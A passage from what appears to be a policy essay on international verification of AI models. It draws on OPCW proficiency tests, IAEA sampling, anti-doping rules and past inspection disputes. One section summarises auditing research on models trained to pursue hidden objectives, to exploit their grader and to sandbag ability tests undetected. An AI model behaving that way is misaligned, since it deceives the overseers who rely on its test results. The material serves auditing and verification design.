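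Atas, the head of Türkiye's designated laboratory, explains that each sample comes with a blank, which is similar material with nothing added, and a control, which contains known chemicals. If a laboratory finds the same chemical at the same level in the sample and the blank, it has probably contaminated them itself or detected something that was always in the soil. If it fails to detect the chemicals in the control, its equipment or method is at fault.

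| Grade | What the laboratory did | Laboratories in the 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| A | Identified all seven chemicals with sufficient data | 12 |
| B | Identified six with sufficient data | 8 |
| C | Identified more than it missed | 3 |
| D | Identified fewer than half | 2 |

A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals correctly but got a D because its data were not sufficient to prove any of them. The examiners want evidence that another chemist could check, so they give no credit for a correct guess. Reporting a chemical that isn't there is a worse mistake, for which the OPCW (2025) used a grade of F in an earlier round. An OPCW fact sheet, *Sampling and Analysis*, calls such false positives one of the biggest challenges in this work because they could damage relations between states.

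Participants can comment on their draft grades for two weeks, and the OPCW then publishes the final ones by name. The laboratories that prepare and mark the tests also get grades. Instructions from the OPCW (1998) told participants to put a code number on their forms instead of a name, and the 2026 results still give each laboratory a code. The codes make it harder for a marker to favour a friend.

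Laboratories from rival states take turns as examiners in OPCW tests. The OPCW's (2025) schedule for 2026 and 2027 assigned a Chinese laboratory to mark the spring 2026 test and the American Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to mark the autumn one. Another OPCW (2025) notice, for a separate test on biomedical samples such as blood and urine, assigned Porton Down to prepare the samples and the Chinese military academy to mark the results.

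The grades show no sign of a Western bias. Since 2023 the Chinese, Russian and Iranian laboratories have received only As, while Livermore and Porton Down have each received a B. Four of the 29 laboratories were under suspension in March 2026. Judging by their grades, these were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania.

A suspended laboratory may do other work for the OPCW but receives no real samples. For biomedical samples, a single C or D, or two Bs in a row, leads to suspension (OPCW, 2024). A laboratory regains its status when it meets the full criteria again. After a C in the environmental tests, that means three good results in a row, which takes about a year and a half at two tests a year. Any laboratory that makes a mistake, suspended or not, must explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it can take the next test.

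### What happens to a real sample

During an inspection, staff of the inspected state or site normally take the sample while the inspectors watch. According to the OPCW fact sheet from about 2014, the inspectors then divide it into eight parts. The inspected state keeps one part, and the inspectors use two on site and set aside five in case off-site analysis is needed, which at least two designated laboratories must carry out. If the inspected state disputes the result, it can analyse its own part.

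The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) follows seven samples from a Ukrainian observation post near the front line. A drone carrying two gas grenades had come down there on 28 February 2025. Ukrainian investigators filmed themselves collecting the grenades, the remains of the drone, and soil and plants from beside the grenades. For comparison, they took more soil and plants from about 15 metres away.

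OPCW staff checked the Ukrainian seals, added their own packaging and seals, and sent everything to the OPCW Laboratory in the Netherlands. Technicians there opened the samples in front of Ukrainian observers, made extracts and divided them into two sets. Two designated laboratories analysed the sets separately. The OPCW kept the remaining material.

Both laboratories found CS, a tear gas, or chemicals related to it in both grenades. Only one found CS in the burned grenade, in the soil from 15 metres away and on the drone's frame, each time at very low levels near the limit of detection. The detailed results show this difference, but the conclusions state that the distant soil and the drone contained CS without mentioning that one laboratory had not reported it. Using two laboratories protects a suspicious state only if that state can see where their results differed.

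The laboratories could not establish where the samples came from. Ukraine had collected them itself, so the OPCW had to rely on seals, videos, documents and six interviews to conclude that nobody had tampered with them. For an AI model, comparing fingerprints would replace much of this evidence.

A hidden control can also test the laboratories during a real case. In 2018, OPCW experts took samples in Salisbury, England, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. The OPCW added a control containing a precursor of BZ, a different chemical agent. Both laboratories that analysed the control reported the precursor, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* reports that Russia's foreign minister publicly treated the substance as a second agent. The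 OPCW could explain the control, but to protect the laboratories' identities, it doesn't share their full reports with member states.

American law limits this system by forbidding inspectors to send samples from American sites abroad for analysis. Critics quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* argue that this undermines confidence in inspections. The samples would have to go to the two American laboratories, and if the OPCW suspended one of them, inspectors could not comply with both the law and the rule requiring two laboratories. A government that won't let chemical samples leave the country is unlikely to let a rival take away the weights of its best AI model.

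### Coded swipes and second bottles

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) hides a sample's origin from the analyst. Its inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear plants with cotton swipes. The IAEA screens the swipes at its laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, and gives each one a code before analysis. An analyst who sees only the code can't easily help a friendly state or harm a rival.

Most of the analysis takes place outside the IAEA's own laboratory, which could handle at most 20% of environmental samples when *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL)* appeared. The network then had 25 laboratories, across twelve states and the European Commission. One of the two British laboratories is at Aldermaston, where Britain designs its nuclear warheads. Governments support this work with money and staff. Britain's contribution to the safeguards system was worth more than £5 million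 between 2021 and 2024, according to UKNNL (2026), the national nuclear laboratory that runs the programme.

The IAEA typically sends samples for two kinds of analysis at the same time, according to its bulletin. Bulk analysis measures all the uranium and plutonium on a swipe together, while particle analysis examines single grains. A few grains of highly enriched uranium might disappear in the bulk average but stand out under particle analysis. Two laboratories that use the same method can make the same mistake, so agreement between different methods is stronger evidence.

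Anti-doping laboratories have a further safeguard, a second sealed sample. An athlete divides a urine sample between an A bottle and a B bottle and seals both. The laboratory receives a code number instead of a name, and analyses the A sample. If it finds a banned substance, the athlete can ask the laboratory to analyse the B sample, and can watch the bottle being opened or send someone else to watch. If the B sample does not confirm the finding, the test counts as negative.

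The same laboratory usually analyses both bottles, so the B sample is more likely to reveal a mix-up than dishonesty by the laboratory. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) therefore also checks its roughly 30 accredited laboratories with samples whose contents it knows. It disguises some as ordinary athletes' samples so that staff cannot take special care with them. Even these checks measure skill and diligence more than honesty, and Moscow's laboratory was WADA-accredited while it helped conceal Russian doping.

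Officials can also store samples for up to ten years and analyse them again with better methods. The International Olympic Committee caught more than 100 athletes by retesting samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games.

The three systems share four devices, and each has a possible counterpart in AI testing:

| Device | Existing example | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Competence proved on known samples | OPCW proficiency tests, WADA's disguised samples | Testers look for faults that others have planted in models |
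| Origin hidden from the analyst | IAEA's coded swipes | Models under code numbers, with names removed from their answers |
| Two independent results | Two OPCW laboratories | Two testers run the same model and probes |
| A part kept for re-analysis | The inspected state's share, the B bottle | A sealed copy of the model, the probes and the answers |

### Finding a planted fault

An AI proficiency test needs models whose faults the examiners know. The most practical method is to train a fault into a model and see whether a tester can find it. Researchers have run several exercises of this kind, but to improve auditing methods rather than to license testers.

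In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the program that graded its answers during training, including by exploiting that program's supposed biases. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because it had learned that the program gave such recipes higher scores. Four teams that did not know about this objective had three days to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

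One exercise with four teams cannot give a reliable success rate, but the difference in access matters for rival states. A state that lets its rival test a model will probably allow prompts but refuse to hand over the weights or training data. The tester would then have the same access as the team that failed. A secure enclave might help, because the tester's tools could examine the weights inside it without the tester seeing them.

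AI agents did worse than the human teams on the same model. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic's agents found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so today's would probably do better.

Finding a fault is harder if the model's makers have tried to hide it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team at UK AISI trained some models to deliberately do badly on ability tests, and another team could not reliably tell them apart from normal models. Some of them imitated a weaker model too well for anyone to notice from their answers. Training the models briefly on correct solutions brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved normal models too, which made them look as if they had been hiding ability. A proficiency test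 would therefore need to include clean models, like the chemists' blanks, so that a tester who flags every model fails.

*AuditBench* (2026) is closer to a stock of test samples. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which direct questions do not reveal. One kind is a secret loyalty to a particular country, the sort of fault that rival governments fear in each other's models.

The OPCW's pass rule would be very demanding for AI testers. Suppose that each test contains seven planted faults, and that a tester finds each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of an A is a = p⁷, and the chance of a B, with one fault missed, is b = 7p⁶(1 − p). The chance of getting three As, or two As and a B, in three tests is

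a³ + 3a²b.

If p is 75%, the tester has about a 2% chance of qualifying. At 95% the chance is 72%, and at 99% it is 98%. A new AI scheme would probably have to start with an easier rule or easier faults. Otherwise, it might have no qualified testers.

The work could be divided as the OPCW divides it. In one round, a Chinese institute would plant faults in some models and leave others clean, a Singaporean institute would mark the reports, and CAISI would be among the testers. In the next, an American institute would plant the faults and Chinese testers would take part. Markers should give credit only for faults that the tester can demonstrate by supplying prompts that repeatedly produce the behaviour. A tester who only writes that the model "seems biased" would get the same grade as the Hungarian laboratory.

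However, a planted fault may differ from a natural one. The thiodiglycol in a proficiency test is the same substance an inspector might find near a weapons plant. A fault researchers train into a model in a week may be narrower, or leave clearer traces, than one that arose by accident over months of training. A tester who fails on planted faults is probably not ready for real ones, but passing is weaker evidence of competence than it is in chemistry.

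### Splitting a model

A custodian can give two testers identical copies of a model and its probes, whereas chemists can never divide soil into perfectly equal parts. The custodian would seal the model, the probes, the instructions and the scoring program together. An American and a Chinese tester would then run them separately and submit their results before seeing each other's. The instructions belong in the package because teams that chose their own in the Network's first joint test got different scores from the same model.

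Even identical packages can give different results, because AI models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose B's model has a 7% chance of giving harmful help on each of 200 probes, and the pass mark is 5%. A tester would see about 14 failures on average, but about one time in six would see ten or fewer and pass the model. If the model instead always fails the same 14 probes and handles the rest safely, every tester gets 7%. Testers can distinguish the two cases by running each probe many times.

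The states also need to agree beforehand on what to do if two tests disagree. Under the anti-doping rule, a failure that the second test does not confirm counts as a pass. This protects the accused, which is reasonable when the penalty is a ban from sport. For a model that might help someone make a nerve agent, the states might prefer to run a third test and keep the model off the market until they have the result.

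Hiding a model's origin is harder than hiding a swipe's. A tester can ask a model who made it, and may recognise its style even if a filter removes the names. But the people or programs that score the answers do not need any contact with the model, and could be given a mix of answers from American models, Chinese models and models with planted faults. If they regularly missed the planted faults, the custodian would know the scoring was unreliable, just as the OPCW would have known there was a problem with the Salisbury laboratories' analysis if they had missed the BZ precursor.

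The tested state already has its model, so it needs the retained part to contain the evidence against it. The custodian could keep the probes and answers locked unless both states consent to open them or an adjudicator orders it. The tested state could then demand a rerun in front of its own observers, as an athlete can with a B bottle. If the probes are too sensitive to share, the observers could watch the procedure but see only the scores.

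### Where the comparison breaks down

A chemical is either present in a sample or absent, at least above the limit of detection, but there is no comparable fact about whether a model is "unsafe". A better laboratory would therefore not have settled the disagreement between the French and English scorers in the Network's second joint test.

Chemists avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the definition to others. The tear gas CS is legal for police but illegal as a weapon of war, so finding it in a grenade does not by itself prove a breach of the treaty. The laboratories in the Ukrainian case reported only what the samples contained. Anti-doping rules also include limits that scientists could reasonably have set higher or lower. An athlete with asthma may take salbutamol, but more than one millionth of a gram per millilitre of urine normally counts as a violation. Laboratories can measure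 the amount without deciding whether the limit is right.

AI testers could follow this example and report that a model wrote a working attack on 14 of 200 target programs, without calling the model unsafe. The states would already have agreed how many successes are too many. This works best for abilities that a computer can check, such as breaking into a simulated network, and badly for political bias or harmful advice, where the tester has to interpret each answer before counting it.

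The OPCW's members have also agreed on what counts as evidence of each chemical. The organisation keeps a database of the measurements that identify more than 5,000 compounds. Designated laboratories supply much of the data, outside experts check it, and a council of member states approves new entries. A state that has approved the measurements for a chemical can't easily dispute them when the chemical is found in its own factory. Rival states could start a similar library of sample AI answers that both have already agreed to score as harmful or harmless.

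Chemical samples decay, so the OPCW's scientific advisers have had to consider how long stored ones can still give credible results. A sealed copy of a model does not decay, so testers could return to it years later with better methods, as the International Olympic Committee did with stored urine samples. But a probe may be useless for future models once a developer has seen it, whereas looking for thiodiglycol in one factory does not make it harder to find in the next.

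Keeping the probes secret matters less for a rerun than for the next test, because a frozen model can't be changed to exploit a leak. If the tested state insists on reading a probe before it accepts a result, the custodian can show it that probe and the model's answer, then retire the probe. If the state contested three of 14 failures, the custodian would retire three probes and keep the other 197 secret.

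## How inspection agencies have answered charges of partiality

Even when a laboratory analyses a sample perfectly, the accused state may reject the result because of who employs or pays the inspectors, or who else reads their files. Iraq, Iran, Russia and the United States have all made accusations of this kind against international agencies, and Iraq's had the most substance.

### American eavesdropping in Iraq

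After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check the chemical and biological weapons and the missiles, and left nuclear matters to the IAEA. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and kept paying them. Iraq complained that some of them were spies.

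In January 1999, American officials confirmed part of the charge. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) describes how inspectors carried radio scanners around Iraq in 1996 and 1997 and recorded the coded messages of Saddam Hussein's security forces. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings. Rolf Ekeus, then UNSCOM's chairman, had approved the recording because the same forces were hiding weapons, and some of their messages warned that inspectors were on the way. In March 1998, the United States took over and installed automatic equipment that sent the messages to its National Security Agency. After that, the United States gave UNSCOM's chairman and his deputy what it judged relevant to their work and kept the rest, including material that might help it destabilise Saddam's government.

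American officials called the extra information a bonus. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, they also argued that UN resolutions had asked governments to help with intelligence, and that Iraq was to blame for using the same forces to guard its leader and its weapons. These arguments reasonably defend collecting the messages, but they do little to justify letting one government decide alone which of them the inspectors could read. UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans let them visit the agency's headquarters to inspect the raw material.

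In March 1999, the Washington Post published a more damaging report. It said that American technicians had installed equipment in 1996 to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, this operation had nothing to do with banned weapons, and the Americans ran it without UNSCOM's knowledge. The evidence is weaker, since it comes from unnamed officials and the White House refused to discuss the operation. Ekeus, his successor Richard Butler and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing about it.

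These reports weakened UNSCOM's standing with other governments, and Russia wanted to abolish it. The reports cannot explain why Iraq barred the inspectors, because it had done so in August 1998, months before they appeared. A panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim advised the United Nations Security Council on what should come next. It wanted inspectors with a clear UN identity, long-term and independent funding, and a rule that nobody use the inspections for any purpose beyond the Council's resolutions. It also passed on a suggestion that a supervisory commission consider Iraq's complaints about the inspectors' conduct.

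In December 1999, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Under its organisational plan (United Nations, 2000), most staff are UN employees, who may not take instructions from any government. The chairman can accept unpaid experts only in special circumstances. Only the chairman and one office receive intelligence from governments, and UNMOVIC may not provide any in return.

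The plan leaves a gap in the one-way rule, because it lets officials tell a government what kind of information would interest them. If an inspector asks for satellite pictures of a particular factory, the government learns that the inspectors suspect it. An AI tester would have the same problem if it asked CAISI about a hidden behaviour it thought it had found in a Chinese model.

The new design did not win Iraq's cooperation. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, told the Council in *An Update on Inspection* (2003) that Iraq refused to accept UNMOVIC for nearly three years. It agreed only in September 2002, after appeals from Annan and Arab states and pressure from the United States. Blix said Iraq then opened every site his inspectors wanted to see, with only one delay. RFE/RL (2003) reported that Saddam still accused the inspectors of "pure intelligence work" in January 2003.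 Blix called such claims far-fetched, though he added that he might not defend every question an inspector had asked.

UNMOVIC had said that it could not presume banned weapons existed in Iraq. The United States invaded in March 2003, and its own search later found no stockpiles of them. UNMOVIC's independence therefore made its evidence more useful to other governments, but UNMOVIC could not stop a state that had decided not to wait.

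### Iran and the use of a finding

The IAEA already had much of what UNMOVIC introduced. Its inspectors are mostly international employees, and it has a regular budget and detailed rules on confidentiality. Iran still accuses the agency of bias, but it complains largely about what other governments do with the agency's findings.

In June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). The United States later joined the attacks. Iranian officials said that the agency had supplied a pretext, and accused it of letting secret information reach Israel. No public evidence proves that Israel used IAEA files to choose its targets. An attack of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the Board's vote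 is very unlikely to have caused it, although the vote may have provided diplomatic cover.

The Board's 35 member governments vote on what to do about the inspectors' reports. A state that dislikes the vote can easily blame the inspectors. An AI tester could be blamed in the same way if its reports went to a council on which the tested state's rivals held most of the votes.

Iran's parliament responded with a law suspending cooperation. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) attributes the suspension to security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on steps to restart inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void two months later, after the Board passed another critical resolution.

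The position had worsened by the end of 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February. In August, Iran's atomic energy chief demanded an agreed protocol for inspecting sites under wartime conditions, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In September, the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). It was the first such referral in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) attributes it to Iran's failure to cooperate over uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites.

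By November, inspectors had still not seen any of the sites bombed in 2025. Their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA could not account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which inspectors should normally verify every month under its guidelines. The United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle remained. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

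According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran said that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. It also raised an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. The worry that inspectors could be paid for information is reasonable, even if Iran is also using it as an excuse. Inspectors know where sensitive sites and materials are, and an AI tester who had seen a rival's model weights would be a tempting target for bribery.

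The IAEA has offered to return through "technical and gradual measures" but has not changed its basic design. Changing it probably would not satisfy Iran, which wants the agency to name the attacks as the main cause of the breakdown. That would mean condemning two of its members, who would then see it as less neutral. The IAEA also cannot promise that nobody will bomb a site after an inspection, just as an AI tester could not rule out sanctions after a failed test.

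### Dissent over Douma

On 7 April 2018, an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a town near Damascus that Syrian government forces were besieging. The United States, Britain and France accused the government of using chemical weapons and bombed Syrian sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the town. Russia and Syria said the government's opponents had staged the attack.

In March 2019, the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine. It did not say who, because the team had no mandate to assign blame. The evidence included two gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace and the other on a bed below a hole in the ceiling. In an internal assessment leaked two months later, OPCW engineer Ian Henderson argued that the cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Leaked emails then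 showed that another inspector had protested that a draft of the report misrepresented the chemical evidence.

The leaks showed that experts inside the organisation had disagreed and that the published report had omitted this, but not that the dissenters were right. The OPCW said that three outside experts had studied the cylinders separately for the report, that Henderson had not been a member of the investigating team, and that the other inspector had left before most of the analysis was done. The leaks still gave Russia a stronger case than a general accusation of bias, and it invited Henderson to address members of the Security Council in January 2020.

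Investigators appointed by the OPCW concluded in February 2020 that both men had broken confidentiality rules. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, said they were not whistle-blowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. However, the inquiry examined the leaks and not whether the cylinders had fallen from the air, which was the question that mattered to an undecided government.

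The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which does have a mandate to assign blame, took up that question. In January 2023, it found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, and that the gas had killed 43 people it could name. It drew on 70 samples, 66 witness statements and computer simulations of how the cylinders fell. It also investigated the theory that someone had staged the scene and found no concrete information to support it. The team's investigation was a much better answer to the dissent than the inquiry into leaks, but its findings came nearly four years after the first report.

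Russia and the Syrian government rejected the finding, and Syria had not let the team into the country. Syria started to cooperate only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Medical staff from Douma then told the news agency AFP that Assad's officials had pressed them to deny the attack.

### The 23 swimmers

In the next case, the United States accused a neutral body, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), of favouring China. Tests at a competition around New Year 2021 found traces of trimetazidine, a banned heart medicine, in 23 leading Chinese swimmers. China's anti-doping agency found traces of the drug in the kitchen of their hotel. It decided that the swimmers had swallowed the drug by accident, and did not suspend or name them. WADA reviewed the file and did not appeal. Some of the swimmers later won medals at the Tokyo Olympics.

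The public learned of this only in April 2024, from the New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD. The head of the US Anti-Doping Agency accused WADA and the Chinese agency of a cover-up. WADA answered that the amounts were very small, that the pattern of positive and negative tests fitted contamination, and that it had no evidence that would win an appeal.

WADA asked Eric Cottier, a retired Swiss prosecutor, to review its conduct. Cottier concluded in 2024 that WADA had not favoured China and that its decision not to appeal was reasonable. He also faulted the Chinese agency's procedure. American critics pointed out that WADA had chosen its own investigator and written his instructions, which covered whether WADA had been biased and whether its decision was reasonable, but not how the drug had got into the kitchen. WADA set up a working group to act on Cottier's recommendations.

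The review did not satisfy the United States government, which withheld its 2024 contribution of about $3.6 million, or 6–7% of WADA's annual budget. Under WADA's rules, a country that does not pay cannot sit on its governing bodies, so the United States lost its seat on the executive committee. The rule protects WADA from financial pressure, but it removed WADA's most persistent critic from the committee. The International Olympic Committee had awarded the 2034 Winter Games to Salt Lake City under a contract that it can end if the United States does not respect WADA's authority. That clause gives the United States a reason to cooperate, but it may also make WADA look like an institution that punishes criticism.

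Most of the damage to WADA came from its secrecy. If it had published the case in 2021, with names removed, critics could have disputed the evidence at the time. By 2024, they could ask why it had said nothing, and even a correct decision looked like a favour. An AI tester that accepts a developer's innocent explanation for a bad result should publish the explanation and its reasons for accepting it, even if it must keep the probes secret.

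### What the safeguards cost

Employing staff directly, as UNMOVIC did, means that no inspector depends on a home government for a salary, but it makes recruitment harder. By April 2000, about two thirds of UNSCOM's professionals had left, mostly because there had been no inspections for over a year, and the new rules gave those who remained no automatic right to a job. Hiring would be even harder for an AI tester, which would compete with companies that pay far more than the United Nations. UNMOVIC compromised by keeping a list of outside specialists, whom it trained in advance and put on UN contracts when it needed them. A tester could do the same with engineers from CAISI or a Chinese institute, and reserve scoring and final reports for its permanent staff.

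UN contracts alone would not have revealed the antennas hidden in UNSCOM's equipment. An AI tester that accepts donated software needs to read the source code and build the program itself. This takes time and skilled people, and it rules out donations from companies that will not show their code.

Many inspection agreements also let a state refuse particular inspectors. This helps when the state has good grounds for suspecting someone, but a state can also use it to exclude the people most likely to find something. In 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. Iraq went further in 1997 by expelling UNSCOM's American inspectors, and UNSCOM withdrew nearly everyone else in protest. An AI agreement could let each state strike five names from a list of 50 before anyone knows who will test which model. A state could still remove the five best testers,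 so the list needs several people with each important skill.

Money gives a large contributor a simpler means of pressure. If the United States and China each paid 40% of a tester's $50 million budget, either could remove $20 million by withdrawing. If no state could pay more than 10%, a withdrawal would cost the tester at most $5 million, but it would need at least ten contributors, and poorer ones might expect some influence in return. UNMOVIC's unusual solution was to draw its money from Iraq's own oil sales, which were under UN control. The AI equivalent would be a fee on every developer whose model is tested. The tester would not have to ask governments for money, but developers would be paying their own examiner, so the fee should not depend on the result or on the developer's choice of tester.

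Refusing all intelligence from member states would be safer politically, but inspectors would miss things that only spies know. In 2018, Israel's prime minister publicly identified a warehouse in Tehran as a secret nuclear store. IAEA inspectors took their own samples there the following year and found uranium particles. They used the tip to decide where to look but based the finding on their own evidence, so a sceptic did not have to trust Israel. An AI tester could treat tips the same way. If the United States says that a certain phrase makes a Chinese model write insecure code, the tester can try the phrase, along with similar harmless ones, and publish only what it can reproduce. But the United States would still influence which models the tester examined most closely, and China could object that nobody was supplying tips about American models.

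If a tester publishes dissent, the losing state will quote the dissenter and ignore the majority. The Douma case suggests that hiding dissent is worse, because a leak then exposes both the disagreement and its concealment. A tester could let any team member who has seen all the evidence attach a signed objection, and print the majority's reply beside it. Some experts may be afraid to sign if their own government dislikes their view, so the tester would sometimes have to withhold their names. It should also expect a few insincere objections from people whose governments asked for them.

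### Will a suspicious state accuse any inspector?

None of this matters much if a state with something to hide will call every inspector biased. Syria under Assad fits this description well. Saddam also repeated the charge of spying against UNMOVIC, even after the United Nations had removed most of the grounds for it.

Iraq accused inspectors of bias even though it no longer had the stockpiles they were looking for, so such an accusation is not reliable evidence of guilt. A state may complain because it is cheating, because inspectors could expose legitimate military secrets, or because it expects its rivals to misuse a fair result. Redesigning inspections can ease the fear of exposure, but it does little to prevent misuse and won't satisfy a state that is cheating.

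Accusers may also rely on the inspectors they accuse. Weeks after Saddam called the inspectors spies, Iraq defended itself by quoting Blix and the head of the IAEA, in a letter reproduced by ReliefWeb. That defense could work only because other governments believed the two officials. A state that expects inspectors to clear it one day has some reason not to destroy their reputation.

The stronger argument for careful design concerns undecided governments. In 2021, OPCW members voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights because of other chemical attacks, although the Douma leaks were public by then. On the IAEA's Board, 19 governments supported the resolution against Iran in June 2025, and 23 supported the referral in September 2026. These votes are weak evidence about design, because governments tend to vote with their allies, the Board's membership changes every year, and Iran's refusal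 to admit inspectors may have changed minds by itself.

Iraq offers better evidence. No Council member voted against Resolution 1284, which created UNMOVIC, but China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999). In early 2003, France, Russia and China all used UNMOVIC's reports to argue for more inspections instead of war, and the United States could not win the Council's approval for an invasion. It is hard to imagine them relying on UNSCOM after the eavesdropping reports. They had their own reasons to oppose the war, but UNMOVIC gave them evidence that the United States could not easily dismiss as Iraqi propaganda.

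An AI tester would have a similar audience in countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia, whose governments must decide which foreign models their ministries and hospitals may use. These governments could act on a credible result even if the state whose model failed never accepted it.

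## How a dispute over an unfair probe could be decided

A health ministry choosing between foreign models may trust the people who ran a test and still wonder whether the tested state has a valid objection to one of the questions. An adjudicator would decide that. Nobody has set up an adjudicator for AI tests between states, but sports arbitrators, trade judges and the members of the chemical weapons treaty have rules for similar complaints, and the makers of AI benchmarks have at least had to correct their own mistakes.

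### Twelve failures and three bad probes

Suppose that A and B agree on 200 secret probes and a limit of 5%, so a model passes if it gives harmful help on ten or fewer. B's model does so on 12, or 6%, and fails. B complains about all 12. The adjudicator finds a mistranslation in one probe, a simulated computer that crashed in another, and a third on a subject that the states had agreed to leave out. It strikes all three. That leaves nine failures out of 197, about 4.6%, and the model passes. (The case is invented.)

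All three decisions were right, but the result may still be wrong because B chose which probes the adjudicator looked at. Striking a probe that the model failed lowers its failure rate. Two strikes would have left 10 failures out of 198, or 5.05%, which is still too high, so B needed all three. Striking a probe that the model passed raises the rate, to 12 out of 199 or 6.03%, so B will never complain about the other 188 probes, even if it can see that some are faulty. Suppose the scoring program missed harmful answers to four of those 188 probes because the model had written the harmful instructions as a story. Counting them would bring the total to 13 failures out of 197, or 6.6%, and the model would fail the test.

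The adjudicator's own mistakes can also help only B. Suppose that all 12 probes were fair, and that the adjudicator wrongly upholds each complaint with probability p. The chance that B gets at least three strikes is

1 − [(1 − p)¹² + 12p(1 − p)¹¹ + 66p²(1 − p)¹⁰].

If p is 10%, B has an 11% chance of turning a fair failure into a pass. If p is 20%, the chance is 44%.

The agreement could let A complain about the probes that B's model passed. A has the opposite incentive, so its complaints would partly balance B's. But both sides would then have a reason to dispute everything, and A would have to read B's answers to find the mistakes.

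### Reducing B's advantage

Reviewers from both states can object to probes before any model takes the test. B does not yet know which probes its model will fail, so it has little reason to object only to those. The agreement can then bar a state from later raising any objection it could have made at that stage. This works for a badly worded probe, but some complaints have to come later, such as when a simulated computer crashes during the test or a scorer misreads an answer. Differential item functioning, the statistical sign of unfairness that school examiners look for, also appears only in results.

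The adjudicator can judge those without knowing how the model did. The custodian mixes the 12 disputed probes with, say, 36 that the model passed, and hands over all 48 without the model's answers. If the adjudicator rejects three of the 12 and nine of the 36, which is a quarter of each group, B has not shown that the probes its model failed are less fair than the ones it passed. Shrinking both groups by a quarter across all 200 probes would leave nine failures out of 150, the same 6% failure rate as before. If the adjudicator rejects three of the 12 and none of the 36, B was probably right about those three.

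When the complaint is about scoring, the adjudicator has to see the answer, but can still score it blind if it is mixed with others that the tester counted as safe. In the example, only this check could find the four harmful stories. B must not tell its own nominee among the adjudicators which probes are in dispute, so the complaint should go to the custodian alone.

Replacing the struck probes from a reserve hardly changes B's incentive. The model would exceed the limit only if it failed at least two of the three replacements. If it has a 6% chance of failing each one, the chance of that is 3 × 0.06² × 0.94 + 0.06³, or about 1%. A reserve is still useful because, if all three struck probes were about attacks on hospitals, replacements keep that subject in the test.

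### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | When it fits | Result for B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Strike the probe | The probe itself is faulty | 9 of 197, or 4.6%: pass |
| Rescore the answer | The probe is sound but the scorer was wrong about three answers | 9 of 200, or 4.5%: pass |
| Replace the probe | Striking it would leave a subject uncovered | Almost certainly a pass |
| Retest with 200 new probes | Someone leaked the probes, or too many are faulty | About one chance in three of passing, if the true rate is 6% |
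| Annul the test | The tester or custodian broke the rules | No result until a new test |

If a probe is struck from the test, it should be struck for every model that took it, including A's. School examiners follow this rule. In 1982, an SAT geometry question listed five answers, all of them wrong. Three of about 300,000 pupils reported the mistake. The examiners dropped the question and rescored everyone, and some pupils' scores went down.

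Retests need a strict limit, because a model slightly over the threshold can pass by chance. If B could take three retests and keep the best result, a model with a true rate of 6% would pass about 71% of the time. B should get one retest at most, and the new result should replace the old one even if it is worse.

### Filing a complaint

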